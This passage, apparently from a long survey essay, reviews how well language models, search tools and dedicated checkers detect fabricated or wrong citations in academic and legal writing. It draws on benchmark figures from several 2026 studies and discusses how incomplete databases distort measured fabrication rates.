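*CiteCheck* compared models with and without web search on a set of physics references, keeping the models, references and grading instructions fixed. The models sorted the references into exact, slightly wrong and fabricated. With search, macro-F1 rose from 62.7 to 73.1 for GPT-5.4 and from 55.1 to 78.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained slightly more than GPT-5.4. Search could therefore explain part of the gap between Xu's results and Shi's, if Shi's models had it.

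These figures also make Xu's result look unusual. Random guessing among three labels would give a macro-F1 of about 33, and every model in the physics test did much better than that from memory alone. On the wholly invented papers, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 79.8 without search and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 82.1. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the fakes, which may make them easier to recognise than natural ones. Even so, a model without search doesn't always do worse than guessing.

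### Looking up the record first

Record matching is an alternative to asking a model whether a reference exists. A program splits the reference into fields, searches bibliographic databases by title or identifier, and measures how closely the best result matches the reference as written.

A common measure counts the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, known as the Levenshtein distance. For titles a and b,

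similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer title).

Suppose a real paper is called "Later school start times and exam results", and a fake citation replaces "exam" with "test". The titles are 41 characters long and four edits apart, so their similarity is 1 − 4/41, or about 90.2%. A program that accepts anything above 90% would accept the fake. A stricter threshold would catch it but also flag genuine titles with typos.

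Xu and colleagues used this 90% threshold in their audit program, which compares titles but ignores authors and years. It searches a computer-science database called DBLP, then Google Scholar, then the web. If all three searches fail, a language model splits the reference into fields again in case the first attempt went wrong. After the team discarded errors in reading the files, 2,530 of the 2.2 million references remained flagged. Human reviewers confirmed 739 of those as invalid and classed another 490 as websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one reference in a thousand, but invalid references are so rare that only 29% of its flags were correct.

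The program's catch rate is unknown. The team checked 400 of the references the program had accepted and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. One percent of 2.2 million references is 22,000, about 30 times as many as the audit confirmed.

Comparing more fields can catch more fakes, but a strict comparison also flags real references that vary in ordinary ways. When Shi and colleagues replaced CiteAudit's judge agent with exact text matching, the system still caught every fake in the manuscripts, but its precision dropped from 86% to 23%. *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)* (Misra and Udandarao, 2026) also reports preliminary gains over exact matching from combining database retrieval with approximate matching and a model's check.

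*CiteCheck* uses a language model only to compare a reference with the record its program finds. The program looks for a matching paper in three large bibliographic databases, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and searches the web if they return nothing close enough. It can also look up a reference with an arXiv number directly in that preprint archive. The model then scores how well the reference and the record agree, from 0 to 10, so it doesn't have to rely on its training to tell whether the paper exists. A reference is classed as fabricated if it scores below 1.25 and as exact if it scores 7.25 or more. The team chose these cut-offs on 190 references and tested the system on the other 792.

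If a fabricated title comes with a working link to an unrelated paper, the lookup still returns a real record. *CiteCheck* therefore has a model review any case in which the link works but the cited title differs greatly from the one in the record.

The full *CiteCheck* system scored 88.7 on macro-F1, compared with 82.9 for the best model asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples. *CiteCheck* used the same Claude model for its comparisons, so a stronger judge can't explain the gain, although the tuned cut-offs may explain some of it. The difference was smaller on wholly invented papers, with an F1 of 98.3 against 94.3. Search already made those papers fairly easy to detect, and record matching helped more in telling a correct reference from one with a wrong detail.

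*Source or It Didn't Happen* describes a similar system. A program gathers records from several sources and compares the fields by fixed rules, and then specialised models give a verdict. The system sorted 2,450 synthetic references into three classes with 97.55% accuracy. Both systems did best on clean, well-structured references, or at least were tested mainly on them. In *CiteCheck*'s set, 85% of the references link to arXiv, where lookup is unusually easy.

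### Five checking tools on the same references

Tools that look up records did less well in an independent comparison. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five publicly available tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty identifiers and works they couldn't verify. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

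| Tool | Problem references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one of the 33 faulty references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 genuine ones. HalRef flagged genuine references about as often as faulty ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. If 2 references in 100 were faulty, as in the earlier hypothetical example, about 4% of the flags from RefChecker or Hallucinator would be correct.

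The sample is too small to rank the better tools. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problem references, and errors within a document tend to be alike. Badalova and Mayr also gave each tool whatever input it could handle, from a whole PDF to a single reference, so the tools didn't all perform the same task. The catch rates include references with wrong details as well as invented papers, because both count as "problem" references.

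The number of false alarms is harder to dismiss. Badalova and Mayr blame tools that misread references in PDFs, limits on database access, settings that users have to get right, and incomplete databases. HalluCiteChecker, for example, searches only three local databases, which mostly cover computing and related sciences. A misread title can make a real paper seem not to exist.

The audit by Xu and colleagues had a false-alarm rate hundreds of times lower, probably because its program compared only titles, its papers came from a well-indexed field, and the team removed reading errors before counting. The five tools mostly check authors, years or identifiers as well, which gives them more chances both to catch a fake and to flag a genuine reference by mistake. Catch rates also depend on whether a partial match counts as a flag. *Hallucination Detector* rated 66 of its 100 known fabrications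 as likely hallucinated and another 28 as partial matches, so its catch rate is 66% without the partial matches and 94% with them.

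## What search tools change: planted errors in legal briefs and the limits of databases

Liu and colleagues ran the same models with and without search to measure how much it helps them find existence errors and support errors in passages from legal briefs. Their dataset, LePhantomCite, includes the 1,000 excerpts from pre-2022 appeal briefs described earlier, half of which contain planted errors. The models had to list every false citation, quotation or legal claim in a passage. This is prompted verification, but it is harder than answering a question about one reference, because the model has to pick out the citations itself and many excerpts contain nothing false.

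The dataset also has 300 short statements of a court's holding, the legal rule that the court decided. Language models wrote these for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, who counted a statement as sound if the model gave a consistent answer when asked twice. By that standard, 115 of the 300 were sound. Liu and colleagues checked each one against Westlaw, a subscription legal database, and could confirm only 42. The full dataset has 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them, about one in four, contain an error.

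### Five kinds of planted error

American lawyers identify a case by its name and by the volume, series and page of the law report where it begins. They often add the page that supports their point. Any of these parts can be wrong, and so can the lawyer's account of what the court decided. The experiment's five types of error come from real court filings.

| Error | How the team made it | Number |
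| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | Gave the case a random volume and page in an invented series of law reports | 158 |
| Mismatched case name | Swapped in the name, or the volume and page, of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong page number | Changed the supporting page to an earlier page of the same opinion | 177 |
| Misquotation | Had a model replace one or two quoted words with synonyms | 167 |
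| Misrepresented holding | Had a model rewrite the legal rule so that it was wrong, or used a false holding from Dahl's set | 416 |

Non-existent cases and mismatched names are existence errors, and the other three types are support errors. A rewritten holding might move the burden of proof to the other party or turn a mandatory rule into a discretionary one. A second legal expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresented holdings and agreed with 95% of the labels.

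When the team planted an existence error, it replaced every mention of that case in the brief. In one brief, *Cinel v. Connick* became *Boone v. Vinson*, with the volume and page left unchanged. If the original name had remained elsewhere in the brief, a model could have flagged the citation because two case names shared one page number, without any information about either case.

### The same models with and without search

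In the runs with search, a model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. Each step was one action, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener (a free archive of American court opinions), searching the web, opening an opinion or searching inside it. The model also kept a running list of every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt, and marked each as pending, correct or false. In the runs without search, it received the same instructions but had no tools or running list. Some of the gain may therefore come from the record-keeping rather than from search.

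The table gives results in percent on the 390 excerpts and holdings that the team set aside for testing.

| Model | Catch rate without search | Catch rate with search | Precision without search | Precision with search | F1 without search | F1 with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 84.4 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 | 66.9 | 25.3 | 16.9 | 32.0 | 27.0 |
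| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5 | 65.0 | 45.9 | 28.9 | 37.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7 | 55.1 | 14.9 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | – | 62.8 | – | 76.1 | – | 68.8 |

All five models caught more errors with search, although Qwen3-8B's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Search was less reliable at preventing false flags. Qwen3.6-27B caught twice as many errors with search, but its precision fell from 46% to 29%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision and F1 also fell. A model that searches has more chances to find a discrepancy, and it may treat an empty search result as a discrepancy.

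Claude Code, which used its own search procedure along with the CourtListener tools, had by far the highest precision. But it runs on a newer model than GPT-5, and the team didn't test it without search, so these figures don't show how much of its advantage comes from the tools. The poor scores in Xu and colleagues' test of 13 models suggest that having a search tool doesn't guarantee a good result.

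GPT-5's figures changed between versions of the study. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues still give a catch rate of 82.8% and an F1 of 60.5%, and they repeat the 82.8% in a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The precision behind each pair of figures follows from the catch rate R and the F1 score F:

precision = F × R / (2R − F).

The newer pair gives 41%, which matches the table, and the older pair gives 48%. In the newer results, GPT-5 catches slightly more errors, but a larger share of its flags are wrong.

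### What 41% precision means for a court clerk

A clerk who checked every flag from GPT-5 would find a real error about two times in five. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 314 errors, of which GPT-5 caught 265. At 41% precision, it must have returned about 650 flags, including about 385 wrong ones, or roughly one wrong flag per excerpt. By the same calculation, Claude Code returned only about 60 wrong flags but missed about 117 errors, compared with GPT-5's 49.

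A clerk with a few suspicious filings might accept GPT-5's false flags to miss fewer errors. For routine screening of every brief, Claude Code seems more practical, because people soon ignore a tool whose flags are usually wrong. Ordinary briefs also contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, which would lower both tools' precision.

The scoring may slightly understate how useful GPT-5 would be to a clerk. A flag counts as correct only if it overlaps the words that the team labelled. If the page number is wrong and GPT-5 flags the quotation because it isn't on that page, the flag counts as false, even though it would send the clerk to the right citation.

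### Why search helps most with existence errors

The team broke down catch rates by error type only for the runs with search. The first column gives the approximate number of errors of each type in the test set, calculated from the percentages.

| Error | Number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | 31 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 58% | 94% |
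| Mismatched case name | 57 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 84% | 49% | 84% |
| Wrong page number | 53 | 53% | 19% | 51% | 26% | 19% | 4% |
| Misquotation | 42 | 95% | 79% | 64% | 43% | 31% | 72% |
| Misrepresented holding | 131 | 83% | 60% | 49% | 51% | 46% | 66% |

A single lookup can expose an existence error, because a citation's volume, series and page identify one place in the law reports. CourtListener returns either nothing or a case name to compare with the one in the brief. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose flags were mostly wrong, caught every non-existent case and every mismatched name.

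With a support error, the same lookup returns a real case with the right name, so the model has to open the opinion, find the relevant passage and compare it with the brief. GPT-5 spent 37% of its steps searching inside opinions. Qwen3-8B spent 15% of its steps that way and almost half looking up citations, which helps explain why it caught 31% of misquotations while GPT-5 caught 95%. Misquotations are the easiest support errors to catch for a model that opens the opinion, because it can search for the exact words, whereas to judge a holding it has to understand what the court decided.

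Even without search, GPT-5 caught about 183 errors in total. Only 88 errors in the test set are existence errors, so it must have caught at least about 95 of the 226 support errors, or 42%, compared with 78% with search. Without search, it could probably recognize some of the rewritten rules as wrong from its training, and some catches may have been luck, since most of its flags were wrong.

The perfect scores on existence errors probably overstate how well these systems would do on real filings. The team used invented series names, which can give a fake away, and never altered a citation that CourtListener lacked. So in this test, a citation to a real series that is missing from CourtListener is always genuine unless the original lawyer made a mistake. A model could do very well by flagging strange series and mismatched names and accepting everything else, but that rule would miss a made-up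 case with a plausible Westlaw number.

### Wrong page numbers

In their blog post, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers, which they attribute to a lack of access to information rather than the model's ability. Free archives often lack the official page numbers, which come from the commercial publishers' editions. In the newer results, GPT-5 catches 52.8%. The newer paper includes a prompt with instructions to read the page markers in an opinion and to treat any citation with a wrong page as false. That prompt may account for the improvement, though the team doesn't describe what changed.

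Limited access to the opinions explains only part of the remaining misses. About 20% of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. If the same was true of the opinions with planted page errors, a model could have checked about four in five of those errors. With the same tools, GPT-5 caught barely half of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught a fifth.

Verma gave models the text of the cited page, so access was no longer a problem. GPT-5 still missed 44% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 23% in briefs. One brief quotes a court on the need to analyse statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that isn't on the page.

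In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something the page doesn't contain. In 92% of the misses where the citation included a word-for-word quotation, the quotation wasn't on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught the error. The model seems to have accepted the page because it dealt with the same dispute.

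Extended reasoning helped somewhat. When Verma turned it on for GPT-5.4, the model's catch rate for citations to the wrong page of a court opinion rose from 49% to 60%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 16% to 13%. The model therefore got better at telling good citations from bad, whereas the stricter prompt in the same study raised both rates. It still missed 40% of the wrong pages, even though it had the evidence available.

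### The cost of checking

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Entries in the dataset average about 3.5 citations, so the model took more than four steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take about 440 steps. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations.

GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and 37% of its misses occurred because it ran out of steps before it reached a verdict on the citation. Another 31% were basic reliability failures, such as returning an answer in the wrong format, stopping before it had checked everything on its list, or overlooking part of the excerpt.

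A higher step limit would probably help, but GPT-5 wasted many of the steps it had. It repeated an earlier search in 52% of excerpts, usually after reaching a dead end, instead of drawing a conclusion. Sometimes it searched again, in slightly different words, for a quotation it had already found. When the second search failed, it became less confident in a correct result. Only 7% of Claude Code's calls exactly repeated earlier ones, but more than a fifth of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed how the tools worked. GPT-OSS 120B took more steps than GPT-5 and caught far fewer errors, so the number of searches is a poor measure of how thorough a check was.

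Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announces an open-source program that checks whether each cited case exists and supports the text, in about eight minutes per document. Its developers tested it on 26 court filings with false citations, but the announcement gives no accuracy figures. Eight minutes may be acceptable for a lawyer, but it is a long time for a language-model judge used in training. At that rate, checking 100,000 answers would take about a year and a half of machine time, although a developer could run many checks at once and most answers are shorter than a court filing.

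Checking only a few claims can make a debate judge's verdicts worse than checking none, although it takes less work than checking them all.

### Genuine cases that a free archive lacks

Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from the briefs they collected. CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these carry numbers assigned by Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. The test set contains 132 such citations, all correct, so it shows what each system does when a search for a genuine case fails.

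Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the missing cases as false, and Qwen3.6-27B flagged 62%. GPT-5 and Claude Code did better, flagging 25% and about 11%, and both looked elsewhere before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the cases through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code tried to find the opinion by its content, which can establish that the case exists but not that the Westlaw number is right.

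One brief cites *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision with a Westlaw number. GPT-5 did not find it in CourtListener. A web search then turned up a federal court document that cites the same decision. A Google Scholar search found nothing, but GPT-5 reasoned that an unpublished decision might well be missing there. It correctly accepted the citation, but its only evidence was that the court document had also cited the case.

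Liu and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the weaker models' false flags to gaps in the archive, but their own figures suggest a smaller effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 citations that were missing from the archive, while its catch rate and precision imply about 1,000 false flags in total. For GPT-5, the missing citations were 33 of about 385 false flags. Some citations appear more than once, so the true shares could be higher, but most of the false flags must have other causes. The models may have misjudged holdings or objected to small differences in quotations. A complete free archive would settle many checks of whether a case exists, but it would not make these flags much more precise.

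Court opinions in the United States are public, but no single free source has them all. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, a person can check a case with what one tribunal called "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of judgments from all the country's courts. CanLII doesn't allow automated agents, so a model with search can't use it. Gaps in free US archives may matter more as models improve, because newer models seem to cite lesser-known cases, which are more likely to be missing. When Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents, GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had been cited more than 500 times. For one GPT-4o version, the median was 105.

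### What a failed search proves

An empty search result can mean that the work doesn't exist, that the database doesn't cover it, that the citation contains a typing error, or that the program searched for the wrong words. The result is stronger evidence of fabrication when the database lacks fewer genuine works. Suppose 2 citations in 100 are fabricated, all of the fabricated ones fail the search, and 10% of the genuine ones fail too. By the precision formula given earlier, only about 17% of the citations that fail are fabricated. If 1% of the genuine ones failed instead, the figure would be about 67%.

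A record that contradicts a citation is stronger evidence of an error than a search that finds nothing. If the cited volume and page contain a different case, or the journal issue's contents page does not list the article, the citation is wrong as written, even if the database is incomplete.

Researchers use different criteria to identify fabricated citations. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who mark computing dissertations, recommends flagging a reference immediately if its identifier doesn't resolve, its link is dead or no database has a matching title. Shi and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if human annotators found no matching record in databases, on publishers' sites or on Google Scholar.

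Other studies require more than one failed lookup before they count a reference as fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, treated 904 references that didn't match the expected publisher's records only as candidates for further checks. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the reference contained details that could be shown to be false. *MagTrace* (2026), a test of how models answer questions about magnetic materials, distinguishes a broken identifier from a missing paper. It searches for titles in Crossref and then in OpenAlex, because Crossref covers older work poorly. It left 41 of 589 citations unscored because the closest title was too ambiguous a match to accept or reject.

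The quick rule of treating any citation missing from the database as fabricated works for screening, as long as someone examines each flagged citation before accusing a student. It is a bad rule for measuring how often models fabricate citations, because it also counts real sources that the database lacks.

### How a larger database lowered the fabrication rate

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how large this error can be. Ovcharov asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and extracted every article of a legal code that they cited. He counted an article as fabricated if it did not appear in a database of citations taken from Ukrainian court decisions.

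The first version of the database had about 467,000 citation records. Ten weeks later, a new version drawn from the same national registry had 331 million. Ovcharov scored the same answers against both.

| Model | Apparent fabrication rate, smaller database | Apparent fabrication rate, larger database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 0.2% |
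| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The answers were identical, but the apparent rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which looked the most reliable of the four with the smaller database, came third with the larger one.

Ovcharov tested whether size alone could cause the fall by simulating smaller databases. If each record survives with probability p, and k records cite a particular article, the article remains in the database with probability

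1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The smaller database had about 0.15% as many records as the larger one. At that rate, an article that courts had cited 100 times would have about a 14% chance of appearing, and one cited 1,000 times about a 78% chance. Rarely cited articles are the most likely to be missing, so a model that cites them appears to fabricate citations. The simulation reproduced the four models' scores on the smaller database to within 1.8 percentage points on average, using no information about the models except their citations. Real gaps are less random than those in the simulation. For example, the smaller database lacked all six consecutive articles on liability for customs offences, so an answer that cited exactly those six looked entirely fabricated.

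The change in ranking is weaker evidence than the fall in the rates. When Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions, no two models differed reliably at any database size, so neither ranking was trustworthy. With the larger database, the models differed by about one percentage point, which is too small to measure with 100 questions.

Ovcharov also checked flagged articles against a separate register of legislation. He checked 54 that the smaller database had flagged in answers from a fifth system, which he excluded from the comparison because it searched the same court registry. All 54 were real. The larger database flagged only four articles from all the answers. Two were clearly fabricated, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was real, but no decision in the database had cited it. The fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, falls within the code's range but appears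 in no edition on the register. It may have been repealed, but Ovcharov couldn't confirm this.

These results make it hard to compare fabrication rates from studies that use different databases, or even the same database at different dates. Subtracting a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did in their audit, reduces the problem if the database covers old and new papers about equally well. A routine update overwrote Ovcharov's smaller database, so nobody can repeat the first measurement exactly. *MagTrace* avoids that problem by saving every lookup result, so other researchers can rescore the answers later.

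### Databases that list works that don't exist

Ovcharov's larger database could also make a non-existent article look real, because it lists an article if any court decision cites it, and that citation could be a typing error. The same thing can happen in any index built from citations.

Databases can list works that don't exist, and Google Scholar is the best-known case. When it finds a reference that it can't match to a document, it sometimes creates a record from the reference alone, as Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. It marks the record "[CITATION]" and counts how often other papers cite it. Many of these records describe real works that aren't online, but others describe works that never existed, and each new citation makes those works look better established.

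Tay examined a fake reference with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so people may have created the reference by misremembering or miscopying a real title. He warns, however, that the journals are so poor that the dates may be wrong. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT, with web search, to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and gave as evidence a page from another journal that had cited the fake. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes identified the reference as fake after finding a social media post that exposed it, but its answer varied with the wording of the question.

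This is a single reference, so it doesn't show how often search confirms a fake. But the reasoning is the same as GPT-5's when it accepted *Walters v. Benedict College* because another court document cited it. For a brief written before 2022, a citation in another court document was good evidence that a case existed. It is weaker evidence for a recent citation, since other filings may have copied the same fabrication from a model.

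Google Scholar blocks most automated searches, so models rarely retrieve its records directly, though they can get the same details from library catalogues and reference managers. Programs that check citations against Google Scholar, such as those of Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, could accept a fabricated citation listed there unless they exclude records with no underlying document.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are safer in this respect, because they appear to show only references that match a work they have indexed. But if the matching is too loose, they may link a fake citation with a slightly garbled title to a real paper by similar authors. A judge that accepts the link would then confirm a different paper from the one the argument cites.

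## Checking the detectors against fabrications that models wrote themselves

A judge's catch rate on planted citations predicts how it will do in real use only if the planted fakes resemble the ones that models produce. Some planted fakes are cruder, such as the cases in Liu and colleagues' briefs that cite invented series of law reports. Others are made differently. Shi and colleagues edited genuine records, while a model writing from memory may produce a reference that is not based on a real one. GPT-5.2 caught a larger share of those edited fakes than of the faulty references in real manuscripts.

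Errors that nobody planted can also make a judge look worse than it is, as the lawyers' own mistakes did in Liu and colleagues' briefs. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the judge had to flag any factual error, but the answer key recorded only whether an answer repeated a planted false claim. Reviewers examined 25 cases in which the judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different error. Two more were mistakes in the key, and one was unclear. None was a confirmed false alarm, but with only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms among such flags could be as high as 12%.

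### The fabricated citations at NeurIPS

Ansari's collection shows what models' own fabrications look like. GPTZero ran its checking tool on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers. Ansari then sorted the citations by their most obvious flaw.

| Type | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total fabrication | 66 | A 2021 journal article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a made-up identifier and link |
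| Partial corruption | 27 | Nine real co-authors of a 2020 paper, listed with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | A working preprint number that belongs to a paper by other people on another subject |
| Placeholder | 2 | A reference that still contains the words "URL or arXiv ID to be updated" |
| Plausible title | 1 | The 2023 work on induction heads by "Nanda, N." |

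Two-thirds of these citations match no real work in any detail. They are more like the wholly invented papers in *CiteCheck* than like Shi and colleagues' edited records. The proportions are approximate, because one person did all the coding and the categories overlap. One of the 27 partial corruptions cites a real paper on a reasoning test called MuSR, but omits two authors, adds one and gives the wrong conference. Under Naboulsi's rules, this citation would probably count as a real work with errors, since the title still identifies the paper.

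Ansari also gave each citation a second type of flaw. For 29 it was a hijacked identifier, so up to a third of the fabrications came with a working link or number for an unrelated paper. A planted fake without a link can't test whether a judge notices that the link and the citation don't match. The coding procedure required a second type for every citation, so the result that all 100 combined two types could hardly have been different, though Ansari presents it as a critical finding.

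One of the fabrications, a non-existent computer-vision paper, also appears in the reference list of a 2024 preprint on endoscopy, from which it was later removed. Ansari believes that a language model learned the reference from that preprint and repeated it, though a human author could also have copied it. Either way, the preprint could mislead a judge that searches for the title, as a citing page misled ChatGPT in Tay's example. References that experimenters have just made up don't appear in earlier papers, so tests that use them may overstate how well search detects fabrications.

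Three to five expert reviewers read each of these papers, yet the fabricated citations were still there at publication, even the two with placeholder text. This is evidence about human reviewers, who had many submissions to read and don't normally check references, and it gives no catch rate for model judges. The collection would also be an easy test for a model judge with search, because it contains only fabrications that GPTZero's tool had already found. But 49 of the 53 papers had only one or two fabricated citations, so a judge reading a whole paper would have to pick them out from a long list of genuine ones.

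### A judge that could answer "unverifiable"

Naboulsi tested a judge on citations that models had written. Twelve openly available models, at different stages of training, answered 900 questions under four prompts and produced 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in bibliographic and legal databases and labelled 8,860 as real, 17,504 as fabricated and 14,476 as unverifiable. A language model with web search then examined those labelled fabricated or unverifiable, one at a time.

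The judge could run up to three searches per citation before answering "real", "fabricated" or "unverifiable". Its instructions defined the labels as follows:

- "Real" covered any citation that still identified an existing work, even with a misspelled author or a dead link.
- "Fabricated" required positive evidence, which could be that no matching work appeared anywhere on the open web or that the identifier led to a different work.
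- "Unverifiable" was for cases in which the searches settled nothing or the tools failed.

These definitions conflict for an obscure paper, because three searches that find nothing could justify either of the last two labels. The "unverifiable" label also protected genuine works less than it seems to. When the judge chose it, Naboulsi kept the database program's label, so a citation that the program had labeled fabricated kept that label.

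Naboulsi validated the whole process twice, labelling citations by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first check, on 50 citations from a pilot study, the process matched his labels on 48 (96%). The database program alone matched 46% of them. But 44 of the 50 citations were real, so labelling every citation "real" would have scored 88%. The process got four more citations right than that, which isn't enough to rule out chance (p = 0.125). These figures imply that it labelled all 44 real citations correctly and caught four of the six fabricated ones. With six fabrications, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 30% to 90%.

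For the second check, Naboulsi labelled 150 citations from the main study, chosen to include more fabrications. The process had an accuracy of 0.719 after weighting to represent the full collection, compared with 0.546 for always answering "real". It caught 57 of the 73 citations he had labelled fabricated, a recall of 0.781 with an interval of 0.67 to 0.86. Its precision was also 0.781, as 16 of its 73 flags were wrong. This time it clearly beat always answering "real", as it was right on 57 citations where that answer was wrong and wrong on 21 where that answer was right.

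The citations behind the 72% score came from different models than those behind the 96% score, and many more of them were fabricated, so always answering "real" would also have scored much lower. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the judge got worse.

The hand labels also reveal which way the errors ran.

| How the citation got its label | Checked by hand | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Databases called it real, and the judge never saw it | 20 | 12 (60%) |
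| Judge called it real, overruling the databases | 45 | 43 (96%) |
| Judge called it fabricated | 60 | 48 (80%) |

The judge rarely accepted a fabricated citation. It more often called genuine works fabricated, so a count based on its verdicts would be too high. The process missed 16 fabrications, eight of which never reached the judge because the databases had confirmed them. It caught 57 of the 65 fabrications that did reach the judge, or 88%. Recall for the whole collection was probably lower than the sample's 0.781, because database-confirmed citations made up 22% of the collection but only 13% of the sample.

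In the pilot, which used citations from a single commercial model, about 4% of the databases' confirmations were wrong. In the main study, 8 of 20 were wrong. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but suggests that the open models may more often attach a genuine identifier to the wrong work, as in many of the NeurIPS citations. He then had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations, and it labeled 1,836 as fabricated. So an error rate measured on one model's fabrications may be far off for another's, even when none of the fabrications were planted.

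The "unverifiable" label was unstable. Naboulsi had the judge repeat 500 verdicts with the same prompts after problems with its web search had cleared up. The judge gave the same label again to 95% of the 421 citations it had first called real or fabricated, but to only 20 of the 79 it had called unverifiable. It changed 43 of those 79 to "fabricated". The "unverifiable" label evidently depends a good deal on which pages the search tool can reach that day. In the re-examination of confirmed citations, about a quarter of the unverifiable verdicts mentioned a blocked page.

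The judge may instead have mistaken some fabricated legal citations for real ones. It couldn't search CourtListener, and it called 57% of the legal citations it examined real, compared with 34% of academic and 27% of medical ones. It settled nearly half of the legal citations after one lookup and called 90% of those real. One search can confirm that a case name exists without confirming that the volume and page belong to it. Naboulsi warns that the study may therefore undercount legal fabrications. Nobody else labelled the citations, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed with him.

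### Wrong and invented norms in Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) also compared a judge's verdicts with people's on citations that models had written. Fifteen models answered questions on Colombian law from memory. GPT-5.4 then judged their answers to 350 of the questions, using ideas from expert reference answers. It also sorted the 5,140 numbered norms (statutes or articles, for example) that the models cited. It called 53.2% correct, 45.2% wrong (the norm existed but didn't support the claim) and only 1.6% non-existent.

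A lawyer and two students checked 323 of the judge's assessments without seeing its verdicts. On answers that cited a norm, they agreed with the judge in 91% of cases about whether the citation was bad. The judge's specificity, the share of sound answers it did not flag, was 100%. This implies that every disagreement was a bad citation the judge missed, the opposite error from that of Naboulsi's judge.

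The flag covers "wrong-or-invented" citations, so it combines support errors with existence errors. The models cited about one numbered norm per answer, so at a rate of 1.6% the 323 answers would contain only about five invented norms. We can therefore learn about wrong norms from the 91%, but almost nothing about invented ones. The 91% is also based on fewer than 323 answers, because some cited no norm, and the paper doesn't say how many did cite one.

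The paper doesn't report a catch rate, but its other figures limit what the rate could be. It gives a value of 0.88 for Gwet's AC1, which corrects the observed agreement a for the agreement e expected by chance:

AC1 = (a − e) / (1 − e), with e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the share of answers flagged, averaged over the judge and the people. With a = 0.91, e is about 0.25, so π is either about 15% or about 85%. If all the disagreements were misses, the judge caught roughly half of the bad answers in the first case and about 90% in the second.

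The second case seems more likely, because the judge found fault with almost half of the norms and one answer can cite several. In that case, people judged only about one answer in ten to be sound, or at most about 33 of the 323. Even if the judge raised no false alarms on so few answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%. The published figures therefore can't establish both a high catch rate and a very low false-alarm rate.

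The same judge was much harsher on the answers as a whole. It rated 8.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer, while the human team rated 41.8% useful, so a judge that is lenient on citations may not be lenient on other things.

### Eight judges with similar scores

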